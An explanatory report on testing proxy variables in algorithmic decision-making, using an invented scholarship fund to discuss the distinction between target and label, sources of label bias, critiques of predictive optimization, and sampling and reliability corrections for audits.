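# Proxy variables in algorithmic decision-making and how to test them

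## What a proxy is and what an audit must show

A proxy variable is an observable quantity that people use in place of one they cannot observe, or cannot afford to observe. Climate scientists estimate past temperatures from the width of tree rings, and economists use national income per head to approximate quality of life. Hospitals, lenders and universities also rely on proxies when they use software to score people and then give treatment, credit or places to those with the highest scores. The software can rank people only by what is in the institution's records, which seldom include the quality the institution hopes to reward, such as talent.

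In this report, the target is the quality or outcome that a decision should serve, whether or not anyone can observe it. The proxy is the observable quantity used in its place. The link is the relation between the two that the institution assumes to hold among the people it ranks, and an audit of the proxy tests that assumption.

Even simple measurement rests on assumptions. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) begins with height. Someone measuring it must decide whether shoes count and whether standing height is the right thing to record for a wheelchair user. A ruler's random errors cancel out over many readings, but socioeconomic status can't be measured directly. An analyst who uses income for it assumes that the two are the same quantity, and often also that the income records contain no errors. The second assumption failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system.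 Human Rights Watch reported that the system totalled wages over a rolling month, so a person who received £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

### Two meanings of the word

Lawyers and computer scientists also use "proxy" for a variable that reveals a protected trait such as race or sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, where a postal code can stand in for ethnicity. A lender may keep race out of its data and still get a model that sorts borrowers partly by race. Hellman (2025) explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that this happens because race often helps to predict the outcome, and the training process finds other features that carry the same information.

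Nobody has settled what makes a variable a proxy in this sense. Hellman sorts the proposed definitions by whether they require a statistical connection with the trait, a history of injustice that explains the connection, or an intention to select people by the trait. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, calls the definition "far from obvious".

How well a stand-in represents the target is a separate question. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a parole board that wants to know who will reoffend but has data only on who was convicted again. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying" but sets it aside to study zip codes and race. An audit of the link between a stand-in and its target examines the kind of proxying in the parole example.

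One variable can be a proxy in both senses. Police forces use arrest records in place of records of crime, and Gamal lists prior arrest among the variables that correlate strongly with race. The two senses still require different tests, because removing all information about race from a model would not show that it predicts the right thing, and using a score that tracked the target perfectly could still be illegal.

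### A scholarship fund, and some statistics

In an invented example, a scholarship fund receives 10,000 applications and can pay for 500. Its target is the quality of the applicant's work. Software gives the written statement in each application a text score. The software learned from the marks that the fund's readers gave to statements in earlier years, so it gives high scores to confident, positive prose. The fund awards scholarships to the 500 applicants with the highest text scores.

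Suppose the average score is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around the average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from 50. Many quantities that arise from a large number of small influences follow the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape. If the scores follow it, about 68 percent of applicants score within one standard deviation of the average, between 40 and 60, and about 95 percent score within two. Only one applicant in twenty scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, or above roughly 66, and the fund's 500 places go to these applicants.

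Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they fit a rising line exactly, at 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. If the text score and the quality of work correlate at 0.5, applicants who score one standard deviation above average do work that is, on average, half a standard deviation better than average.

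How much a given correlation is worth depends on how choosy the fund is. With 500 places for 10,000 people, and with normal curves and a straight-line relation for both quantities, the arithmetic gives these results:

| Correlation between score and quality | Funded applicants who are truly among the 500 best | Average quality of the funded group, in standard deviations above the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
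| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | about 70 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | about 120 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 500 | 2.1 |

A lottery would deliver the 25 in the first row. At 0.5, the funded group is clearly better than the pool, so the score is useful, but about three-quarters of the money still goes to people outside the best 500. Whether that is good enough depends on what the fund promises its applicants and what it would do instead.

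### From goal to decision

Four steps lead from the fund's purpose to its list of winners: goal to target, target to label, label to score, and score to decision.

Goals are usually vaguer than targets, and an institution usually has several. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, considers a university that ranks applicants by the grades it expects them to earn. The ranking favours people who will take easy classes and ignores the diverse interests that admissions officers also look for. The scholarship fund made a similar choice with "quality of work", which leaves out part of the goal if its founders also hoped to help people who lack money. Sometimes the goal itself is the problem. A health system that ranks patients by predicted cost may have picked a poor proxy for medical need, or its goal may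 have been to save money.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Institutions tend to use an outcome they already record, which the textbook calls a "target of convenience". Police forces have arrest records, though many crimes never lead to an arrest and officers choose whom to arrest. Hospitals have billing records. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, observe that much healthcare data exists to support insurance billing, so a model that predicts costs is a natural product of the institution, not just a naive programmer's mistake. The fund had its readers' marks, which record what a reader thought of a statement. The marks are therefore already a proxy for the quality of the work, and the text score is a proxy for the marks.

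Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, define this gap mathematically, again using college admissions as an example. A college might want applicants with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal. Grit belongs to the construct space, which holds the features the college would use if it had full access to them. A survey-based grit score belongs to the observed space. The distortion of a mapping from the construct space to the observed space is the largest difference, over all pairs of applicants, between the pair's distance in one space and their distance in the other. Since nobody can observe the construct space, a claim that the distortion is small begins as an assumption.

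The step from label to score can fail simply because the model predicts badly. US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of life-threatening sepsis. When Wong and colleagues tested it on outside data in 2021, it missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients, as Liu and colleagues recount.

An accurate score can still lead to a poor decision. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that required job-seekers to attend employment and training services if a model predicted a long spell on unemployment benefits. Black and colleagues, who studied the programme in 2003, improved on the predictions of earlier models but found that the predicted length of the spell was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A score that ranks people by need may therefore not rank them by likely benefit. A decision can also make the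 outcome it is meant to prevent more likely. *Against Predictive Optimization* cites evidence that when a judge sets a higher bail amount because a model predicts reoffending, the higher amount can increase the chance of reoffending.

### What accuracy on the label leaves open

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on cases held out of the training data. This accuracy measures only how well the model predicts the label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the unobserved target, Y for the label and Ŷ for the prediction, and divide model building into two parts. In the measurement part, developers decide how recorded data will represent Y*. In the prediction part, they fit a model to that representation. Held-out data include Y but not Y*, so developers can use them to test the prediction but not the measurement.

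A score that closely predicts the readers' marks can still be a poor measure of the work's quality. Suppose the text score correlates at 0.9 with the marks, which would count as an excellent model, and the marks correlate at 0.3 with quality. The correlation between score and quality must then lie within 0.9 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.3²)), or between about −0.15 and 0.69. If the model reproduced the marks perfectly, its correlation with quality would be exactly 0.3, the same as that of the marks. But the fund does not know how strongly the marks correlate with quality. Without that figure, the 0.9 is compatible with any correlation between score and quality, including a strongly negative one.

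Chouldechova and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, which Guerdan and colleagues recommend to developers. Developers imagine an oracle that predicts the label without error and ask which worries would remain. For the fund, nearly all of them would remain. Even perfect predictions of readers' marks would not show whether people who write winning statements do good work.

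A model trained on correct records can still be misleading. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) retells how Rich Caruana's team built models in 1995 to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, meaning that a patient who died had an 86 percent chance of receiving a higher predicted risk than a patient who survived (guessing gives 50 percent). A rule-based model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records, very probably because doctors often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. But a doctor deciding on admission needs to know how patients would fare under equal care, and the rule was dangerous by that standard. Tal uses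 the term "label-matching" for the idea that a model is accurate to the extent that it reproduces good labels, and argues that decision-makers need more than that.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that the usual fairness checks compare a model's performance across groups and do not directly address whether it predicts the intended quality. For example, a model can predict the wrong quality equally accurately for men and women.

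Practitioners tend to stop at accuracy because it is easy to state. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. Several had strict cut-offs for predictive performance, and one used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should proceed. Their standards for whether the label measured the right thing were looser and varied with the stakes and available resources. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that performance can be expressed as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

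### Why institutions use proxies anyway

The first reason to use a proxy is that direct assessment takes time. If an expert needed one hour to assess each applicant's actual work, the fund would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one person's working time, and the applicants want an answer by spring. Direct assessment can also take time from the people being assessed. A data scientist at a maths-tutoring company told Guerdan and colleagues that extra tests would take time out of a crowded school calendar, so the team settled for data it had.

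Software is also consistent. A fixed scoring rule gives an essay the same score every time, while two teachers may mark it differently. Building a model also requires an institution to state its goal explicitly. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* cites work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, whose hand-written rules put veterans ahead of households especially burdened by rent, though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic aim. The authorities rarely gave their reasons. To use a prediction model, they would have had to agree on an explicit target, which others could then have disputed.

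These are good reasons to use a proxy, but they are not evidence for the link. In the textbook's example, a coach picks the track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, a method that is fast, cheap and perfectly consistent. The fair comparison for the text score is with whatever the fund would otherwise use, which might be a panel of tired readers who disagree with one another and whose judgments also need testing.

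### Three questions for an audit

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) sets validity, reliability and value alignment as the minimum requirements for using algorithms in high-stakes decisions. Comparing scores cannot settle whether the fund should reward quality of work or need, because that is a question of values. Once the fund has settled on its target, an audit of the ranking must answer three questions.

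To test whether the score tracks the target now, the fund needs independent evidence about the quality of applicants' work, because neither the software's accuracy nor the readers' old marks can show this. For instance, experts could examine the work of a sample of applicants without seeing their text scores. The sample has to include people the fund would reject based on the ranking, or it will learn nothing about the talent it turns away.

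An audit must show for which groups a proxy tracks what it stands in for. A correlation of 0.5 across 10,000 people is an overall figure. The correlation may be strong among applicants who write in their first language and close to zero among the rest, who would then compete for scholarships on a measure that predicts little about their work.

The link between the software's scores and the readers' marks may not last once the fund ranks people by those scores. The marks date from years when no software scored the statements. Applicants who learn what the software favours can have their statements rewritten in a more confident tone without improving their work.

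## Stating the target and the assumptions behind the proxy

At the start of an audit, before anyone opens a data file, the institution writes down what it is deciding, what it would ideally know about each person, and what the software predicts. It then lists everything that would have to be true for the prediction to stand in for what the institution would ideally know.

Finding out what an algorithm predicts can take some investigation. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes an imaginary auditor who asks a healthcare team which variable its "risk engine" predicts. The team leader answers that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts each patient's healthcare costs over the next year. The auditor then learns that the team uses the tool to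 pick patients for a programme of extra care. For that, the team needs to know which patients have health needs that extra care could relieve. The guide calls the predicted costs the actual target, or label, and these health needs the ideal target.

### The procedure

The decision comes first because the target depends on it. An extra-care programme has few places, so giving one to a patient who doesn't need it takes it from one who does. Emergency department triage, by contrast, decides who gets a quick first assessment. That assessment uses few resources, and Obermeyer and colleagues care much more about critically ill patients who wait than about healthy ones who are seen early. The scholarship fund is like the extra-care programme because it has only 500 places, so every mistaken award displaces somebody.

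The next step is to state the target in words that make sense to someone who has never seen the data. For the triage project, Obermeyer and colleagues first asked emergency physicians and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. They then worked out which diagnoses and laboratory results in the hospital's records matched the list. People who start from the records are likely to describe their goal in terms of what the records contain.

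The fund's phrase "quality of the applicant's work" also needs to be more precise, because it could mean the work applicants have done or the work they would do with the money. Suppose the trustees decide it means work the applicant has finished by the closing date.

The institution then writes the label beside the target. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a table with columns for the target, the label and the risk of bias. The healthcare rows below come from their guide.

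| System | Ideal target | Actual label | Why the two may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Equally ill patients use different amounts of care, depending on race and insurance |
| Prediction of missed appointments | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
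| Grading of knee X-rays | Severity of arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees on the X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain |
| Scholarship text score | Quality of finished work | Readers' marks for written statements | Good work and good statements may come from different people |

Last, the institution lists the assumptions that connect the two columns and, for each, an observation that would refute it. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case in the guide, shows why the refuting observation matters. An American prison system set a minimum height and weight for new staff because the job required strength. It assumed that small applicants were weak and didn't give a strength test, which could have refuted that assumption. The Supreme Court ruled that the requirement discriminated against women.

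"Statements reflect ability" is too vague for the list of assumptions, because almost any result is compatible with it. "Applicants whose work is equally good get the same marks on average, whatever their first language" is better, because the fund could refute it by finding that average marks differ by first language among applicants whose work experts rate equally. The fund should also decide beforehand how large a difference would refute the assumption, or it will be tempted to excuse whatever it finds.

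### Five ways a label can mislead

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues offer a checklist for this step with five sources of "target variable bias", their term for systematic differences between a target and its label.

1. Measurement error occurs when the label records something other than the target. An employer who uses managers' reviews to measure job performance will have this problem if managers give better reviews to people they like.
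2. Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcome. If a school tutors the students who are most likely to fail, some will pass because of the tutoring. A model trained on their results will treat similar students as safe, although they would fail without help.
3. Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision selected. A child-welfare agency may learn whether a report leads to foster care only if it investigates the report.
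4. Selection bias occurs when the earlier decision favoured some kinds of people over others. Courts that have usually denied bail to members of a group have few records of how they behave after release, and models that predict re-arrest perform worse for such groups.
5. Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may treat a patient because of an electrocardiogram that the model never receives, and the heart problem it reveals also affects how the patient fares. Comparing treated and untreated patients with identical records will then give the wrong idea of what the treatment does.

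Measurement error can affect any label. The other problems arise only when the decision can affect the outcome, so which problems the fund has to list depends heavily on how it words its target. An award can't change work that the applicant finished before the closing date, so measurement error is the main threat. The fund should also check whether its readers marked every past statement or only a shortlist.

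If the trustees had chosen the quality of applicants' work five years later as their target, all five problems would apply. The fund would mainly have records of people it had supported. It would have picked them partly for qualities that also help a career, and its money would have changed what they produced. A fund that wanted its money to make the greatest difference would have an even harder task, because it would need to compare what each applicant would do with and without an award, and nobody ever observes both.

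Researchers have mostly studied the easy cases. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people use predictions to make decisions. In 66 of them, the experimenters assumed that the label was the target, that the person and the model had the same information, and that the decision did not affect the outcome.

### The Oracle Test

The Oracle Test, which involves imagining perfect predictions, can reveal problems that a checklist leaves out. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in a study of software that helps staff at a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Green and Chen later used it to argue that better predictions of a defendant's risk need not produce better decisions about pre-trial release, because a judge must also weigh the defendant's liberty.

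If the fund's software gave every statement exactly the mark that the readers would have given it, some complaints would no longer apply, such as that it misreads unusual statements or needs more training data.

The oracle would not resolve other complaints. A gifted painter who writes badly would still lose to a weaker painter who writes well. If the readers were swayed by confident prose, or by statements that a parent or teacher had polished, the oracle would give those statements the same high marks. If two readers would have given the same statement different marks, it isn't clear which mark the oracle should predict. A founder who wanted the money to go to poor applicants would be as unhappy as before.

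The exercise helps the fund decide where to focus its effort. A better language model could address only the complaints that disappeared. The rest require a different label or evidence about the work itself, and the founder's complaint needs a decision by the trustees.

The test assumes perfect predictions, so it cannot reveal problems caused by prediction errors. It would not have caught the failure of the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in outside data. The test also depends on participants to imagine what could go wrong, and it does not estimate how large any problem they raise would be. A trustee who has never met an applicant with a paid writing coach, for example, may not think to worry about one.

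### How people choose labels in practice

The fifteen data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* typically started with the data they had, rather than an ideal target, and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough. Besides validity, they considered how well a model could predict the label, how simple it was, what it would cost, and whether it would work at other institutions. Guerdan and colleagues spoke to each of them for about an hour in late 2023. Eight worked in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then chose a label for an invented project, such as a model to find students who were "academically at-risk".

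Some of their choices had little to do with the target. One participant working on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Another set out to predict complications of diabetes, found that heart problems were hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. The model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to the new label, so its success may have meant little. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a tool for doctors.

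Other participants checked their labels carefully. A developer of essay-scoring software printed out student essays and asked colleagues who had been teachers to explain the grades. Another, defining diseases in pets, went through 20 to 30 rounds of corrections with a vet. One participant abandoned a model for coeliac disease after noticing that it was trained only on patients who already looked ill to their doctors, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone.

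An improvised label can work well. One participant measured "academic work ethic" by the gap between students' grades and the grades their test scores predicted. Students who scored poorly on this measure later proved more willing to copy homework, and the measure was also consistent with which students stayed enrolled and graduated. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

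The same pull towards available data appears in published research. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, in *Burying the Lead* (2025), examined ten recent papers on software that uses the text of health records to support clinical decisions. For each they worked out the ideal label from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the label the developers had used. Three did not match:

- A tool for finding the best treatment for lower back pain predicted which treatment patients had in fact been sent for, with no data on whether it worked.
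- A tool for catching overlooked depression in cancer patients learned from recorded diagnoses, which by definition leave out the overlooked cases.
- A tool for sorting referrals according to a hospital's guidelines learned from old decisions that did not always follow them.

All three teams discussed the mismatch in their papers but carried on because the data still suited some other goal, such as saving staff time or testing whether free text improves predictions. They were less candid in their summaries. The abstract of the back-pain paper mentions "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model could not identify. The sample of ten shows that developers can recognise an invalid label and keep it, but it is too small to establish how often this happens.

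Software that trains models quickly may strengthen the temptation. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose labels for two models. One model was meant to identify students whose mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the other those whose academic performance had suffered. For each task, participants could use any of ten survey answers, or any two joined by "or", which makes 10 + 45 = 55 candidates. The software trained a model on each candidate they tried and showed the model's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it identified.

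The researchers prepared four versions of the software, and each student used two of them. One version gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the candidates by predictive performance, by relevance to the goal, or by a combination of both. A language model estimated relevance from the similarity in meaning between the candidate's description and the goal's.

Students who had no recommendations, or a ranking by performance, chose labels that were easier to predict and less relevant than those chosen by students who saw relevance scores. The average gap in relevance was large, between 1.1 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students without recommendations tended to begin with relevant labels and drift towards predictable ones. They seem not to have noticed, since students rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average whichever version they used.

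The relevance score was a proxy too, and the researchers also used it to measure the result. They found the same pattern when they calculated relevance from the students' own comparisons of candidate labels, which makes the drift more credible. The benefit of showing a relevance score is harder to interpret, because people may simply favor high scores, whatever the scores measure. Guo and colleagues also caution that experts may be less easily swayed than students in a one-hour session. Still, an institution can guard against the drift with little effort by having people rank the labels for relevance before they learn how well a model predicts each one.

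### The case against predictive optimization

Some critics doubt that better documentation can justify most of these systems. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan use "predictive optimization" for systems in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution acts on the prediction. In the 2023 draft of *Against Predictive Optimization*, they argue that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, so critics need not prove harm each time. At a minimum, they say, a system should deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised.

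They raise seven objections. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the label may not match the target. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is later used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Error rates can differ between groups in ways that technical adjustments don't fix. A proper appeals process would use up much of the money automation saves. Finally, people change their behaviour to suit the model.

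To test these objections, the four researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and selected eight consequential ones. These included COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and HireVue, which predicts job performance. They found at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight systems.

Some of that evidence is only partial or circumstantial, including the evidence for all seven objections to Velogica, which estimates risk for life insurers. The researchers attribute such gaps to secretive companies and a lack of published studies. A more basic difficulty is that a system with all seven faults can still be better than whatever it replaced.

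Defenders of prediction rely on that comparison. Johnson and Zhang, who studied the housing authorities' hand-written rules, argue that such rules often sort people into crude categories and that nobody tests whether they work. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. The critics reply that simple formulas can often match the accuracy of machine learning, and that agencies could test their rules. They also say that they have not come across a real policy problem that works like the umbrella decision.

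Field results don't fully support either side. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study of Wisconsin's school dropout prediction system that suggested the system had little or no effect. The Georgia State trial tested the advising and the data together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

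The critics have since shifted their emphasis somewhat. The abstract of the 2024 journal version of *Against Predictive Optimization* no longer calls the practice presumptively illegitimate and instead argues that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". All four critics also coauthored the paper by Liu and colleagues, which treats a prediction as one part of an intervention and recommends comparing the whole intervention with what the institution would otherwise do. But their project page for *Against Predictive Optimization* still places the burden of justification on the developer.

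The fund's text score falls outside their definition because it imitates past judgments and doesn't predict anyone's future. They exclude automated essay grading for the same reason. But they say that software of this kind inherits every weakness of human judgment except inconsistency. The objections about labels and changed behaviour also apply fully to the fund.

The fund should include their alternatives in its comparison. One is a partial lottery, which picks winners at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. If the fund drew its 500 winners from the 2,000 applicants with the highest scores, and the score correlated at 0.5 with quality, the winners' work would be 0.7 standard deviations above average instead of 1.0. At a correlation of 0.3, the loss would be smaller, from 0.6 to 0.4. But tiny differences in score would no longer decide who gets a scholarship.

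The fund could also offer more scholarships. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) shows mathematically that wider access can bring larger gains than better prediction, even when predictions explain very little of the outcome. The fund can compare the two options by adding up how far each winner's work stands above the average. By that measure, about 130 extra scholarships would achieve as much as raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. Which option is cheaper depends on the size of a scholarship and the cost of a better score.

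### Whether merit can be a target

Everything so far assumes that the target exists. A sceptic could deny this about merit. People disagree about whether merit lies in talent, effort or achievement, and about how much credit to give someone who achieved less with fewer advantages. If these disagreements have no right answer, there is no fact about which applicants have the most merit, so a proxy for merit can be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

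Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, makes a related point about hiring. An employer's software might use a candidate's similarity to current employees to predict whether the candidate will be a good employee. In Cofone's view, who counts as a good employee depends on values. The software's accuracy is then always relative to an output that somebody chose, and people can reasonably ask whose definition of accuracy it uses.

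The fund can concede that no measurement will reveal what merit is and still state a narrower target, such as the quality of finished work, judged by published criteria for technical skill and originality. The claim that high scorers do better work by those criteria is then factual and could be false.

This reply holds only if the criteria are definite enough to apply. If two experts rate the same portfolios separately and their ratings barely correlate, either they mean different things by quality or their judgments are too erratic to use. In both cases the fund has no workable target. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because experts trained in the same tradition may share its prejudices. The fund could bring in judges trained in other traditions and check whether they agree too.

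The trustees may also disagree about merit within the narrower target. Suppose some care more about skill and others about originality, and the two are uncorrelated among applicants. If the text score correlates at 0.5 with skill and 0.1 with originality, the 500 winners would average 1.0 standard deviation above the applicant mean in skill but only 0.2 in originality. By adopting the score, the trustees would favor skill without having voted to do so. If they wanted to weigh the two equally, the score's correlation with the combined quality would be (0.5 + 0.1)/√2, or about 0.42.

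The trustees therefore don't need to agree on a definition of merit before an audit can start. An auditor can test the score against each definition that has serious support. If the score fails on all of them, the fund should drop it, and the trustees can settle the definition later. If it passes on skill and fails on originality, the trustees will know that they have to choose between those two definitions.

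The target can also be limited to what would happen under a given decision. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes*, argue that such counterfactual outcomes are usually the right target when predictions guide who gets what. They add that value-free predictions can help or distort public deliberation, depending on whether they concern actual or counterfactual outcomes. Trustees with different ideas of merit might still agree about what an applicant would produce with a scholarship. However, intervention effects, selective labels and the rest of the checklist would apply again to that prediction.

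The narrower target survives the sceptic's objection, but it limits what the fund may say. With good evidence, the fund could tell rejected applicants that people with higher scores tend to do work that experts rate more highly, but not that the applicants deserved a scholarship less.

### The fund's completed list

In the list below, the target is the quality of finished work, judged by published criteria, and the label is the readers' past marks. The fund should first test whether better work goes with higher marks, because if it doesn't, most of the other assumptions hardly matter.

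| Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The founders want to reward good work above all | Trustees who compare anonymous pairs of applicants repeatedly prefer the poorer one to the one with better work |
| Experts can recognise good work by the published criteria | Two experts rate the same work separately and their ratings barely correlate |
| Applicants who do better work write statements that earn higher marks | Experts who see only the work give ratings that are unrelated to the marks |
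| Equally good work earns equal marks in every group of applicants | At the same expert rating, applicants who write in a second language get lower marks |
| Readers respond to what a statement reports, not to its tone | Readers give a higher mark to a more confident version that contains the same facts |
| The applicant wrote the statement | Applicants who write a short account under supervision get very different marks for it |
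| Readers applied the same standard every year | Today's readers mark old statements again and find some years too generous |
| The marks cover the full range of past applicants | The archive has marks only for statements that passed an earlier screening |
| The software predicts marks as well for new applicants as for old ones | Readers mark a random sample of this year's statements and the scores predict those marks less well |
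| Applicants don't write to please the software | Scores rise from one year to the next while expert ratings of the work stay the same |

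## Getting evidence about the target

To test its text score, the fund needs a reference measure, which is a better but more expensive measure of the target. The fund collects this measure for a sample of applicants and compares it with their scores.

Since the target is the quality of finished work, the fund could ask experts to judge portfolios. But one applicant may submit a short film and another ten years of paintings, and a teacher may have helped with either. The fund could instead give a sample of applicants a supervised task in their own field, with the same time limit and no help, and have a panel of experts rate the results. The drawback is that this assumes people who do well on the task also have better finished work. To test that assumption, the panel should also rate some of the same people's portfolios.

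### Whom to assess

The fund draws 300 of its 10,000 applicants at random, which gives everyone a 3 percent chance of selection. The sample then represents the pool within a margin of error the fund can calculate. The fund would learn much less from 300 volunteers, because nobody knows how likely each kind of applicant was to volunteer. For the same reason, it should pay people for their time and follow up with those who don't reply. If a quarter of the people selected stay away because they have jobs, the sample underrepresents applicants with jobs.

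A random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of the 500 people with the highest scores. A fund that mainly wanted to know about its likely winners could divide the pool into strata and sample them at different rates, for example 150 people from the top 1,000 and 150 from the other 9,000. The chance of selection would be 15 percent in the top group and 1.7 percent in the other. To describe the whole pool, the fund would weight each person by one divided by that chance, so a person from the top group would count for 6.7 applicants and anyone else for 60.

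Unequal weights reduce precision. The loss is usually measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 183, so for questions about the whole pool, the stratified sample is only about as precise as a random sample of 183 people. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, recalls Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a fixed budget between strata, which is to assess more people where the errors vary most.

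### The panel

Three experts rate every piece without seeing the text score, the statement or one another's ratings. An expert who knew that the software had ranked someone highly might rate that person's work more generously, and the ratings would then partly reflect the text score.

Experts make errors even when they work blind. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by a difficult item, a rater's lasting habits, and passing conditions such as tiredness. If the same three people rate everything, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally and doesn't affect the correlation. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of tiredness and personal taste, but it can't remove a mistake that all three make about the same piece, and their agreement would hide it.

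Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that would recur if the fund repeated the measurement. The average of k experts' ratings has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between any two experts' ratings. If r is 0.37, three experts give a reliability of 0.64, and six would give 0.78 but need twice as many ratings. If each rating takes an hour, three experts need 900 hours in total, while one expert would need 10,000 to assess everybody.

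A reliability of 0.64 is respectable for human judgments of performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites average reliabilities for job performance measures of 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other workers.

The fund's figure covers only disagreement between experts. If an applicant was ill on the day or had bad luck with the task, all three experts may rightly agree that the piece is poor. The fund could measure this kind of noise by giving some applicants a second task on another day.

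### Correcting for the panel's noise

Among the 300 applicants, the text score and the panel's rating correlate at 0.30. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.19 to 0.40, calculated by a method that captures the true correlation in 95 percent of samples. The whole interval is above zero, so the score carries some information about quality.

Noise in the panel's ratings makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Each rating is Q + e, where Q is the average that a very large panel of similar experts would give and e is noise. With a reliability of 0.64, Q accounts for 64 percent of the variance in the ratings, so its standard deviation is √0.64 = 0.8 times theirs. If the noise is unrelated to the text score, the score has the same covariance with Q as with the ratings. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the score's correlation with Q is 0.30/0.8 = 0.375.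 Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.8 gives 0.24 to 0.50.

That interval is calculated as if the reliability were known, but the fund has only estimated it. If the true reliability were 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.42, and if it were 0.8, the correlation would be 0.34. For example, Sackett and colleagues estimated that assessment centres, where candidates perform simulated work, predict job performance with a correlation of 0.29, assuming a reliability of 0.60 for the performance measures. But most assessment centres test managers, and when the researchers used the reliability for managers, 0.46, the estimate rose to 0.33.

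The text score is noisy too, since an applicant might write a better statement on another day. If scores for two statements by the same person correlated at 0.8, the fund could also divide by √0.8 and report a correlation of 0.42. But that would be the correlation for an applicant's average score over countless statements, and the fund will award its money on the basis of one. Noise in that one score causes the fund to reject good applicants, while noise in the panel's ratings doesn't affect who gets a scholarship, because the fund uses them only for the audit. Researchers who study selection tests use "operational validity" for a correlation corrected for noise in the outcome but not in the test. *Admission testing for higher education* reports figures with both kinds of correction and bases its discussion on the operational ones.

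The correction is safe only if the panel's errors are unrelated to the score. If the task includes a written commentary, and confident prose impresses the experts as easily as it did the readers, the experts' errors will raise the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.8 will inflate it further.

### When only the winners have outcomes

Assessing the 500 winners instead of a random sample would make the score look almost worthless, even if nothing else went wrong. It would be cheaper, because the fund already knows the winners and can ask them for a piece of work.

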